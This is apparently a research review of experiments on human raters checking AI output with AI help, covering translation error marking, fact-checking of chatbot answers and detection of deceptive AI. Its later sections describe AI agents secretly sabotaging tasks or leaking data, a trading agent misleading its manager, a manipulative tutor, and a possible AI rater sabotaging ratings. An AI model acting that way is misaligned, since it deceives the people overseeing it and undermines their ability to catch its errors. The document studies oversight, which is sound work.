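The experiment used 207 English segments, each with 13 German versions, one by a human translator and 12 by machines. Professional translators corrected GEMBA's marks. The figures for unaided annotation come from the earlier study by Kocmi and colleagues, in which eight bilingual annotators rated the same translations.

| | Unaided | With machine marks | Machine alone |
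|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Share of marks labelled major | 37% | 46% | 45% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | – |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 | – |

The machine's marks saved annotators only about 10% of their time. The abstract emphasises that time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the machine had placed most of those marks. Showing annotators three translations side by side, without any machine marks, saved more time. In an English–Japanese experiment in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), this cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds, although annotators also marked fewer errors (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9).

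Some of the increase in marks may have come from using different annotators. Kocmi and colleagues had a second unaided group, ten translators, who marked 1.00 errors per segment and gave an average score of 84.5. Since the people who saw machine marks were also translators, this group may be the fairer baseline. Compared with this group, the number of marks rose by about two thirds instead of more than tripling, but the average score fell by 7.8 points instead of 5.1.

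### Errors that the machine left unmarked

To check whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The machine's error marks stayed on the rest of the translation, but the random words had none. Each annotator rated both the damaged and the intact version.

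| | Unaided | With machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the damage | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version got a lower score than the intact one | 86% | 76% |
| Average score, intact version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score, damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The assisted group marked more of the damage than the unaided group. They would probably have marked less if they had treated unmarked text as safe, as some radiologists seem to treat unmarked areas of a scan. But marks are an imperfect measure of what people notice. Unaided annotators often gave the damaged version a lower score without highlighting the nonsense, so many of them had probably seen it. People who are already correcting marks may be more inclined to add one.

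The scores matter more for ranking systems, and they separated damaged from intact translations less often when annotators had machine marks. The damaged versions scored the same on average in both groups, but the intact ones scored almost four points lower with machine marks. Over-flagging is a plausible cause, since several highlighted "errors" make a good translation look worse than it is.

Both differences could also come from the annotators themselves. Kocmi and colleagues gave the same test to a third unaided group, professionals experienced in a more detailed method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). These professionals marked 76% of the damage, and their marks gave the damaged version a lower score in 78% of cases. Translators with machine marks therefore performed much like experienced professionals without them.

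Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the translators did not over-rely on the machine, partly because they made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. But as with the students who labelled tweets, steady behaviour does not rule out too much trust from the start. Better evidence is that the translators reacted to the machine's mistakes, accepting 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after. This reaction was partly misdirected, because a missed error is a reason to search the unmarked text more carefully but is little evidence about whether the existing marks are right.

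Random words are also much easier to spot than most translation errors. A missing "not" in a fluent sentence would be a harder test, and *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) included one among its 13 planted errors, along with swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw suspected errors highlighted by one of two automatic methods or by a method based on what earlier translators had changed. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%, depending on the method.

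Highlights can evidently help people find subtle errors. However, each method highlighted most of the planted errors, so the experiment mainly measures the benefit of correct marks. It has only a few cases in which a method missed an error in both languages. All six translators without highlights corrected an addition to the text that one automatic method failed to highlight, but only three of the six who used that method did. The same method missed a wrong acronym, which one of six translators corrected without highlights and two of six corrected with them. These numbers are too small to show whether a missing highlight makes people less careful.

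Highlighting an error did not guarantee a correction either. One method highlighted all 13 planted errors, but its users corrected only 60% of them.

### Real errors or accepted false alarms?

Unaided annotators missed many real errors that a machine could find. An independent set of expert annotations for the same English–German translations contains 3.37 marks per segment, more than twice as many as the assisted translators made. Lack of time may explain much of the shortfall. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), professional translators examined English–Russian translations without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked an average of 4.66 errors, while annotators in the standard WMT campaign spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65.

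A version of GEMBA found 44% of the errors that these slower experts marked, whereas the WMT annotators found 21%. Many of its marks must therefore have been useful, although this comparison does not show how many were false alarms. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, scores from translators who saw machine marks also matched the independent expert ratings more closely than unaided scores did, which suggests that most of the extra marks were correct.

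The translators rejected few of the system's marks, even though it was designed to flag too much. They removed the mark in 28% of the segments where the system had marked exactly one error. A rough calculation from the published distribution suggests that, across all segments, they removed about 0.3 marks per segment and added about 0.4. Some of these changes only moved a mark by a few characters, so the translators rejected even fewer marks outright. An expert would have to check the remaining marks, without knowing where they came from, to establish how many were right.

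The Italian results of Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights can also prompt unnecessary work. Translators who saw automatic highlights changed 13% to 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those without highlights. Yet in a sample of segments, evaluators found about as many errors in the finished translations of those who had highlights (99 and 119, depending on the highlighting method) as in those of translators who did not (98). Each figure comes from only three people, and the Dutch translators edited less when they had highlights. Most translators in the study said the highlights had not influenced their editing.

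False alarms distort a ranking most when some systems receive more of them than others. GPT-4 was one of the 12 translation systems in the English–German experiment and also the model behind GEMBA. Both GEMBA alone and the translators who corrected its marks ranked GPT-4's translations first, while the independent experts ranked the human translation first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours systems built on the same model as the marker, and suggest using two different models to generate the marks. Parsers gained a similar advantage when they were tested on trees corrected from their own output, though in this case GPT-4 was also marking the errors in its own translations.

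### Reviewing one's own, another person's and a machine's marks

A machine's marks may help partly because they make people look at a translation critically, and a person's marks might do the same. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of marks in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Their 18 raters were professional translators who regularly used MQM, a method in which raters give each error they mark a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score.

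The material was news translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Three raters first marked every document from scratch. One of them then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks from a machine, either GEMBA or a version of Google's Gemini trained for the task. The researchers did not tell the raters where any of the marks came from, though raters may have recognised their own.

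The first four columns of results show percentages of the marks already on the screen, with a range where the two language pairs differ. The last column is a rough calculation of the number of marks after the review for every 100 made by a rater working from scratch.

| Marks under review | Deleted | Changed | Kept unchanged | Added | Marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's own | 10–11% | 6–8% | 81–83% | 30–41% | 119–131 |
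| Another rater's | 21–25% | 12–13% | 62–67% | 55–59% | 134 |
| A machine's | 25–29% | 23–28% | 48% | 174–202% | 91–103 |

Raters deleted machine marks only slightly more often than another person's marks, but they changed about twice as many machine marks. They also found many errors they had missed the first time, even when they reviewed their own work. When they started from a machine's marks, however, they ended up with about as many marks as when they started from scratch.

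In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, GEMBA marked over three times as many errors as the unaided annotators. Here, unaided raters marked 2.7 times as many errors as the two machines, one of which was GEMBA. Whether a system flags too many errors or too few can therefore depend on which group of annotators it is compared with.

This makes it look risky to skip segments in which GEMBA marked nothing, as Zouhar and colleagues suggest in the earlier study to save money. Those were 24% of the segments, and translators left 88% of them unmarked too. Skipping them would have reversed the order of only one pair of systems in that study's data. But the translators had seen that GEMBA marked nothing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the segments had no errors. The raters in the Google study, who added roughly two marks for every one by a machine, might have found more errors.

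Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would accept false marks. In one document for each language pair, they marked one or two random words in every segment as a major error, avoiding anything the three original raters had marked. Reviewers kept 12.8% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. Because the original raters had marked none of these words, reviewers working unaided would have marked close to none of them, so most of this is over-reliance in the causal sense. A few people accounted for much of it. The median rater kept 8.8% of the false marks for Chinese–English and 13.5% for English–German, while one English–German rater kept 78.8%. Reviewers would probably keep plausible false marks more often than random ones.

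The researchers had no gold labels, so they judged whether reviewing improved quality by measuring agreement between different raters. They calculated how often two sets of marks gave the same verdict on a pair of translations (the first is better, the second is better, or they tie). The table compares one rater's marks with those of a second rater who had reviewed a third rater's work.

| Marks compared with the reference | English–German | Chinese–English |
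|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| Rater's own, after review | 64.1% | 55.3% |
| A machine's, after review | 63.0% | 55.2% |

Reviewing another person's marks helped about as much as reviewing a machine's. For English–German, agreement with a reference, which was marks that a different rater had made and then reviewed, rose from 59.8% to 64.1% with another person's marks and to 63.2% with a machine's. For Chinese–English, it rose from 52.8% to 55.3% with another person's marks and to 53.0% with a machine's.

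These comparisons involved different people and different starting marks, so agreement is better evidence of accuracy here than among people who correct the same suggestions. The increases in agreement therefore suggest that reviewing made the marks more accurate.

The cause of the improvement from machine marks is unclear, though, because everyone who reviewed them had already marked the same translation from scratch. Reviewing one's own marks improved agreement by about as much, so the benefit may have come mostly from seeing the translation a second time. Riley and colleagues conclude that machine marks improve quality without taking more human time, because reviewing them took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. But familiarity with the translations could also explain the time savings, and the first round of marking took time as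 well. A fair test would give machine marks to raters who had never seen the translations and compare them with equally experienced raters working alone.

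## Raters checking the facts in chatbot answers

Raters checking whether a chatbot's answer is true usually have to find the evidence first, which takes time and skill, whereas someone checking a translation can compare it with the original text.

AI developers have a strong interest in making fact-checking easier for raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If raters regularly accept a certain kind of falsehood, this training can teach the chatbot to produce more of it. Raters can then miss the same kind of falsehood when they test the new model.

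Checking also gets harder as models improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, gives the example of an AI that writes a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but they could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI had flagged as flawed. But raters given a persuasive explanation with the answer may always defer to the AI, according to the same document.

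Expertise alone may not be enough to check claims accurately. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from the specialists' own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and planted errors in four in five of these. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which increasingly capable AI systems disputed labels and gave evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. Some of that improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

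If AI checkers are more accurate than typical raters, developers could leave the checking to them. Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved: people may catch errors that AI misses, human values can only come from humans, and a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. A commenter on their forum post disputed the second reason, arguing that an AI good at prediction could work out what a human committee would decide without the committee meeting. For factual claims, that dispute matters much less than whether people catch errors that AI misses, which experiments can test.

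### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared several kinds of help. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true, for example that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool whoever had to check them.

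One group saw only the claims. Each other group also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs, and the verdict in its single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether that verdict was right, including for groups that never saw it.

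| Help | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

A wrong explanation lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with no help, so over-reliance on it caused errors that people would otherwise have avoided. People who trusted a wrong explanation often said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the subject.

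Overall, people with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for people with paragraphs and 59% for people without help. People with explanations took less than half as long as people with paragraphs. The similar accuracy depends on how often ChatGPT was right. Compared with paragraphs, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, explanations therefore lead to higher accuracy than paragraphs only if the machine is right more than about 70% of the time (19 ÷ 27).

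Showing raters arguments both for and against a claim removed the over-reliance but also much of the benefit, because ChatGPT could produce a convincing argument for a false claim. In one example, it supported a claim about a baseball manager's all-time ranking by making up the ranking. Reading the paragraphs along with the explanation took as long as reading the paragraphs alone, and did not make raters significantly more accurate than reading the explanation alone.

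These figures are rough because each group had only 16 people. The accuracy of the group without help is also a low baseline, because its members were mostly guessing, whereas a professional rater would at least have a search engine.

### Sending the uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used more realistic material and let their unaided raters search the web. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, said that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people with special training in fact-checking set each sentence's gold label by majority vote.

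The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives an overall verdict of accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 25 of 33 outputs, the AI's answer was "accurate" with 76% confidence.

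The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for single crowdworkers. A majority vote among several crowdworkers raised the human figure to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both). The scoring slightly disadvantages people because it treats "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, while the AI always gave a verdict.

Although the AI was more accurate than people overall, it was less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore used a method they call confidence-based hybridisation, or routing, which kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the crowdworkers' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, so routing got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone.

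| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right | Right after routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 | Not used | 1,513 |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 169 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | | 1,713 (89.3%) |

In percentage points, the gain is the difference in accuracy on the routed sentences multiplied by their share of the whole set:

**(71.3 − 60.5) × 280 ÷ 1,918 = 1.6 points**

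Adding this to 87.7% gives 89.3%. The result is complementarity, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences. The gain is small because the AI was already right about most of the others.

Routing also leaves about 125 of the AI's 236 errors uncorrected, because they were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, which raters would never see. Even if people judged all 280 routed sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would be only about 93.5%. Raising the threshold would show raters more of the AI's errors, but also many more correct verdicts, which they would sometimes replace with wrong ones.

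Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overestimated. Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 74%, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one exact threshold. It is less clear whether the result carries over to other material, since *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that routing added little on average across a wider range of tasks.

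### What the raters saw

The next question was whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. It may have found useful web pages even when it reached the wrong verdict, so it might help people even though it was less accurate than they were on these sentences.

The researchers illustrate the AI's output with a sentence about strawberries as a good source of vitamin C. They could show or hide each part of the output:

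- **Search results:** the AI's queries and a short extract from each web page it found.
- **Evidence:** the quotations it selected, such as one giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another giving 58.8 mg of vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries.
- **Reasoning:** the separate claims in the sentence and a summary of how the evidence bears on each.
- **Verdict:** accurate or inaccurate.
- **Confidence:** for instance, "high (95%)".

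The researchers divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people and ran all ten at the same time. One group worked unaided, one saw only search results, and one saw search results and evidence. Six saw various combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, as in a one-round debate. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

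The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences for the most informative groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
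| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. One chart in the paper shows an unaided baseline of 69.3%, but the results split by right and wrong verdicts are consistent with 67.3%.

Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were the most accurate group when the AI was right, but roughly 16 points less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who also saw a confidence score did much the same. They were 84% accurate when the AI was right and clearly over-relied on it when it was wrong. Showing only a verdict did not significantly reduce raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the effect was too close to significance to conclude that this approach is safe.

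Showing evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI may have found the right page but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who reads only the quotation can still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues point out that they can't separate cases of misleading evidence from cases of mistaken reasoning, because they sorted sentences by the AI's final verdict and not by the quality of what it found.

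Routing also helps explain why raters did better with evidence alone. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong, so the addition helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. That is close to the 70% implied by Si and colleagues' results. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of those routed to people. Routing removes most of the cases in which a verdict would help and leaves those in which it is most likely to mislead. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller forms helped raters more than evidence alone, but the AI was more accurate than the raters on those sentences anyway.

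The opposed arguments had little effect in either direction, perhaps because people ignored them. The arguments were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. The result therefore gives little reason to reject debate between AI systems as a method.

The case for evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Evidence was the best of nine kinds of help, but its advantage over the unaided group (p = 0.023) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. It was significantly better than only two of the other eight, the opposed arguments and the verdict with confidence. The AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so the experiment could have missed a harm of a few points.

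The researchers also offered raters a bonus for getting at least 80% of their answers right. It was equal to an hour's pay, far more than the bonus in the emissions experiment. With the bonus, unaided raters were more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67% instead of 61%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the over-reliance. Raters with the bonus who saw evidence scored 72.4%, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

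Raters took longer per sentence with each of these forms of help than with none, so the only possible benefit was accuracy. They took longest with search results alone, presumably because they had more to read.

### Evidence and explanations in other experiments

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as a study's location or findings. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third read an AI-written explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

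People worked faster with paragraphs than with the full article, and were about as accurate. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and missed more errors. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complicated answers. The test put explanations at some disadvantage, because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Despite the instruction, the AI sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A tool that gave its honest assessment would probably mislead people less often.

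The search used the AI's answer to choose the paragraphs, so a wrong answer could lead to the wrong part of the article. The full text avoids this problem, and Irons and colleagues suggest using it for more complex checks.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) offer a partial counterexample. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was uncertain, and a third read neither. Everyone could open two evidence documents with a click, and almost everyone did.

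People who read an explanation of the verdict followed 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 35.5% for people who read no explanation and 32.1% for those who read about the AI's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant. Easy access to evidence may have protected people from misleading explanations, but everyone had that access, so the experiment couldn't test this. People who read explanations were also less likely to open every document: 55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without explanations.

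The task may also have encouraged caution, because people could choose to do more research instead of using the AI's verdict, without having to call it wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people had to decide between true and false. When ChatGPT was wrong, those given paragraphs and an explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those given only the paragraphs.

### How much was practice?

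Jain and colleagues report a final overall accuracy of 91.3% for routing combined with evidence, up from 89.3%. In an extra round, 264 people rated the 280 uncertain sentences with search results and evidence, so that each sentence had enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided vote in the first round.

The raters behind those two totals differed in experience as well as in the help they received. The extra round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had already practised the task, whereas the raters behind the 89.3% had worked earlier, without that practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher figure.

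In a later round, single unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the ten-group experiment. The raters had gained experience by then from these studies and from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Some of the less accurate raters may also have stopped taking part, which would raise the average even if no individual rater improved.

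Evidence no longer made a significant difference for these practised raters. Showing them the AI's complete output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered single-rater accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. After routing, overall accuracy was 88.9% when raters saw the complete output and 90.3% when they worked unaided. Routing still helped in both cases, since the AI alone scored 87.7%.

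The table puts the rounds side by side. The figures marked "about" are calculations from the totals after routing.

| Round and help | Single raters, 280 sentences | Majority vote, 280 sentences | All sentences after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, unaided | – | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Ten-group, unaided | 67.3% | – | – |
| Ten-group, evidence | 73.3% | – | – |
| Extra, evidence | 75.1% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
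| Later, unaided | 74.1% | About 78% | 90.3% |
| Later, evidence | About 76% | About 80% | 90.5% |

When raters with and without evidence worked at the same time, evidence raised the accuracy of single raters by 6 points. Practice alone raised it by about 7 points. Raters with both did hardly better than raters with only one. Evidence may have spared newer raters tasks that experienced raters had learned to do themselves, such as choosing good search terms and finding the relevant passage.

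Practised raters without any help reached 90.3%, so practice alone can produce about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The true share may be larger, because the rounds also differed in how many people voted on each sentence, and larger groups tend to vote more accurately. The later round averaged 3.6 ratings per sentence, while the comparison behind the 91.3% used up to about 5.5. Shi and colleagues had this problem in their own data, where extra ratings made the unaided group look more accurate than it was until they removed those ratings.

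Comparing the two rounds with evidence gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra votes. Individual raters were about equally accurate in both rounds, but their combined accuracy was 0.8 points higher in the extra round, which had more votes per sentence. If more votes had helped the practised unaided raters by the same amount, their combined accuracy would have been about 91.1%, almost the same as the 91.3% with evidence.

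This estimate may understate the benefit of evidence. Raters in the extra round had less practice than those in the later one, so some may still have needed the help. They may also have been more careful than the first group, since they completed about 15 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first round, although the first round included many easier sentences.

The fairest comparison for experienced raters is within the later round, when people rated the same sentences during the same period and the researchers used equal numbers of ratings. In that comparison, evidence raised the total after routing from 90.3% to 90.5%, or about four sentences out of 1,918.

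## Lay raters answering hard questions and detecting deception with AI help

Jain and colleagues made fact-checking slightly more accurate by routing the AI's least confident verdicts to people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gain on a much wider range of hard tasks. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 420 people on 1,886 items from nine sources. The participants came from Prolific's pool of experienced AI raters and were not experts in the subjects.

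The published results cover eight of the nine sources. They leave out a set of short factual questions, on which the model was right over 98% of the time. The researchers used 40% of the items to tune the routing and scored people and the model on the remaining 952. Three people answered each item, and the table gives the accuracy of their majority vote.

| Source and task | People | GPT-5-mini | At least one right |
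|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: facts to find online | 69.4% | 86.7% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY: questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard: reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: specialist questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda: a tutor that may be manipulating the user | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
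| SHADE-Arena: an AI agent that may be sabotaging its task | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies: an assistant that may be defending a falsehood | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% |

Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the people's scores are not a purely unaided baseline.

### Why routing gained so little

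The best routing rules reached 69.3% accuracy, with four more right answers than the model gave on its own. Three were in FACTS Search and one was in GPQA Diamond.

| | GPT-5-mini right | GPT-5-mini wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People's vote right** | 390 items (41.0%) | 85 items (8.9%) |
| **People's vote wrong** | 266 items (27.9%) | 211 items (22.2%) |

Routing can improve accuracy only on the 85 items in the top right cell, and it sent just 9 of them to people. The net gain was four, so routing must also have replaced about five right answers with wrong ones. The model's average confidence on the 85 items was 65%, not far below the 77% on items that only the model got right. Even a threshold chosen with hindsight on the test items would have reached only 69.5% accuracy.

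A gain of four items could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had a 5.4% probability of detecting an effect that small, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a benefit. They had chosen the sample size based on the larger effect that Jain and colleagues found.

### Confidence and deception

Routing gained nothing on the three deception sources, although they offered the most to gain, making up a fifth of the test items but a third of the 85 that only people got right. A confidence score is useful for routing if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. In a sample of 191 items from all eight sources, when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher score about 80% of the time. On the deception items, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they hold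 no information about which of those answers are wrong.

Some of the model's confident answers that were marked wrong may have been right, though. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary office task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent completed the secret task and harmless if it did not. An agent that tried to leak data and failed would count as harmless, and a reader who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who later reused these transcripts, found one labelled harmless that contained the leak the model had described.

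People scored 42% on SHADE-Arena, where calling every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67% because about two thirds were deceptive. They seem to have trusted the agent too readily. People are not much better when they can ask questions. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players interrogated two chatbots, one of which had permission to deceive them. Players picked the deceiver 56.6% of the time, while a simple rule based on signs such as short, hedged and less helpful answers was right 75.6% of the time.

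A warning from an AI may not overcome this trust. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. On a 100-point scale, people adjusted accusations of lying by an average of 19 points toward truthful, but adjusted verdicts of truthfulness by only 5 points toward lying. With an accurate detector, their scores ranked a true account above a false one 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector alone. They also moved furthest from the most confident accusations, but that is partly arithmetic, since someone who ignores the detector and answers near the middle will always be furthest from an extreme verdict. The lies were told by humans. The study had no group without the detector, so it shows that people relied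 on the detector too little, but not whether its verdicts helped.

In Hidden Agenda, people and GPT-5-mini missed different things. People caught the tutor working toward asking for a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links. This suggests routing items by type instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues tried this by giving a newer model written rules based on such patterns and letting it decide who should answer. Averaged over eight datasets, this routing was about one point worse than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On Liar's Bench, another deception test, it was about 5 points better than the AI but 6 to 7 points worse than asking people.

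### Showing two likely answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short reason for each, then gave their own answer.

In one example from the follow-up by Shi and colleagues, which used a similar method, people judged whether an AI trading agent's message was deceptive. The agent had bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The help offered "yes", because the agent was obscuring the real basis for the trade, and "no", because it had partly disclosed the tips. Three people working alone said no, which matched the gold label. Three people with the help said yes, although with less confidence. The label is debatable, but the help changed the answers.

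The main comparison used 122 uncertain items, on which GPT-5-mini was right 37.7% of the time. The last column covers the other kind of help, splitting the question into parts.

| | No help | Two answers | Split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single people, all 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |
| Single people, AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Single people, AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
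| Majority vote, all 122 items | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% |

Two answers raised individuals' accuracy by almost 10 points, to just above the model's. But the model's 37.7% comes from a vote among 20 of its responses, so the fairer comparison is with people's majority vote. By majority vote, people with help got only four more questions right than people without it, and one more than the model.

Most of the improvement came where the model was already right, with a gain of 17.4 points compared with a non-significant 5.3 where it was wrong. This kind of help makes people more accurate without making them much more useful to a system that already has the model's answer. Overall accuracy after routing was 69.3% with or without the help.

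AI help was most useful when it gave people something specific to check in a long text. On six deception items, the majority was wrong without help and right with it. The AI in the transcript was deceptive in all six, so the suggestion may have prompted people to reconsider behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless. The help seems to have lowered accuracy on FACTS Search, where the majority was right on 9 of 20 items without it and 6 with it, perhaps because people checked the suggestions instead of searching for themselves.

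Earlier experiments with competing answers found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), arguments for opposing answers had little or no effect on accuracy. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either. Those experiments deliberately paired a right answer with a wrong one and presented arguments for both. GPT-5-mini's two answers were its best guesses, so choosing one of them was a better strategy.

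### Was it over-reliance?

Xu and colleagues call the pattern "overreliance" because people gained from the help only where the model was right. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time.

However, accuracy on the 76 items that the model got wrong did not fall below the unaided baseline. People scored 24.6% with help and 19.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +12.7 points, so a large average loss is unlikely. The result shows that people failed to catch the model's errors, but not that the help caused additional ones. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since people got about four in five of these items wrong without help.

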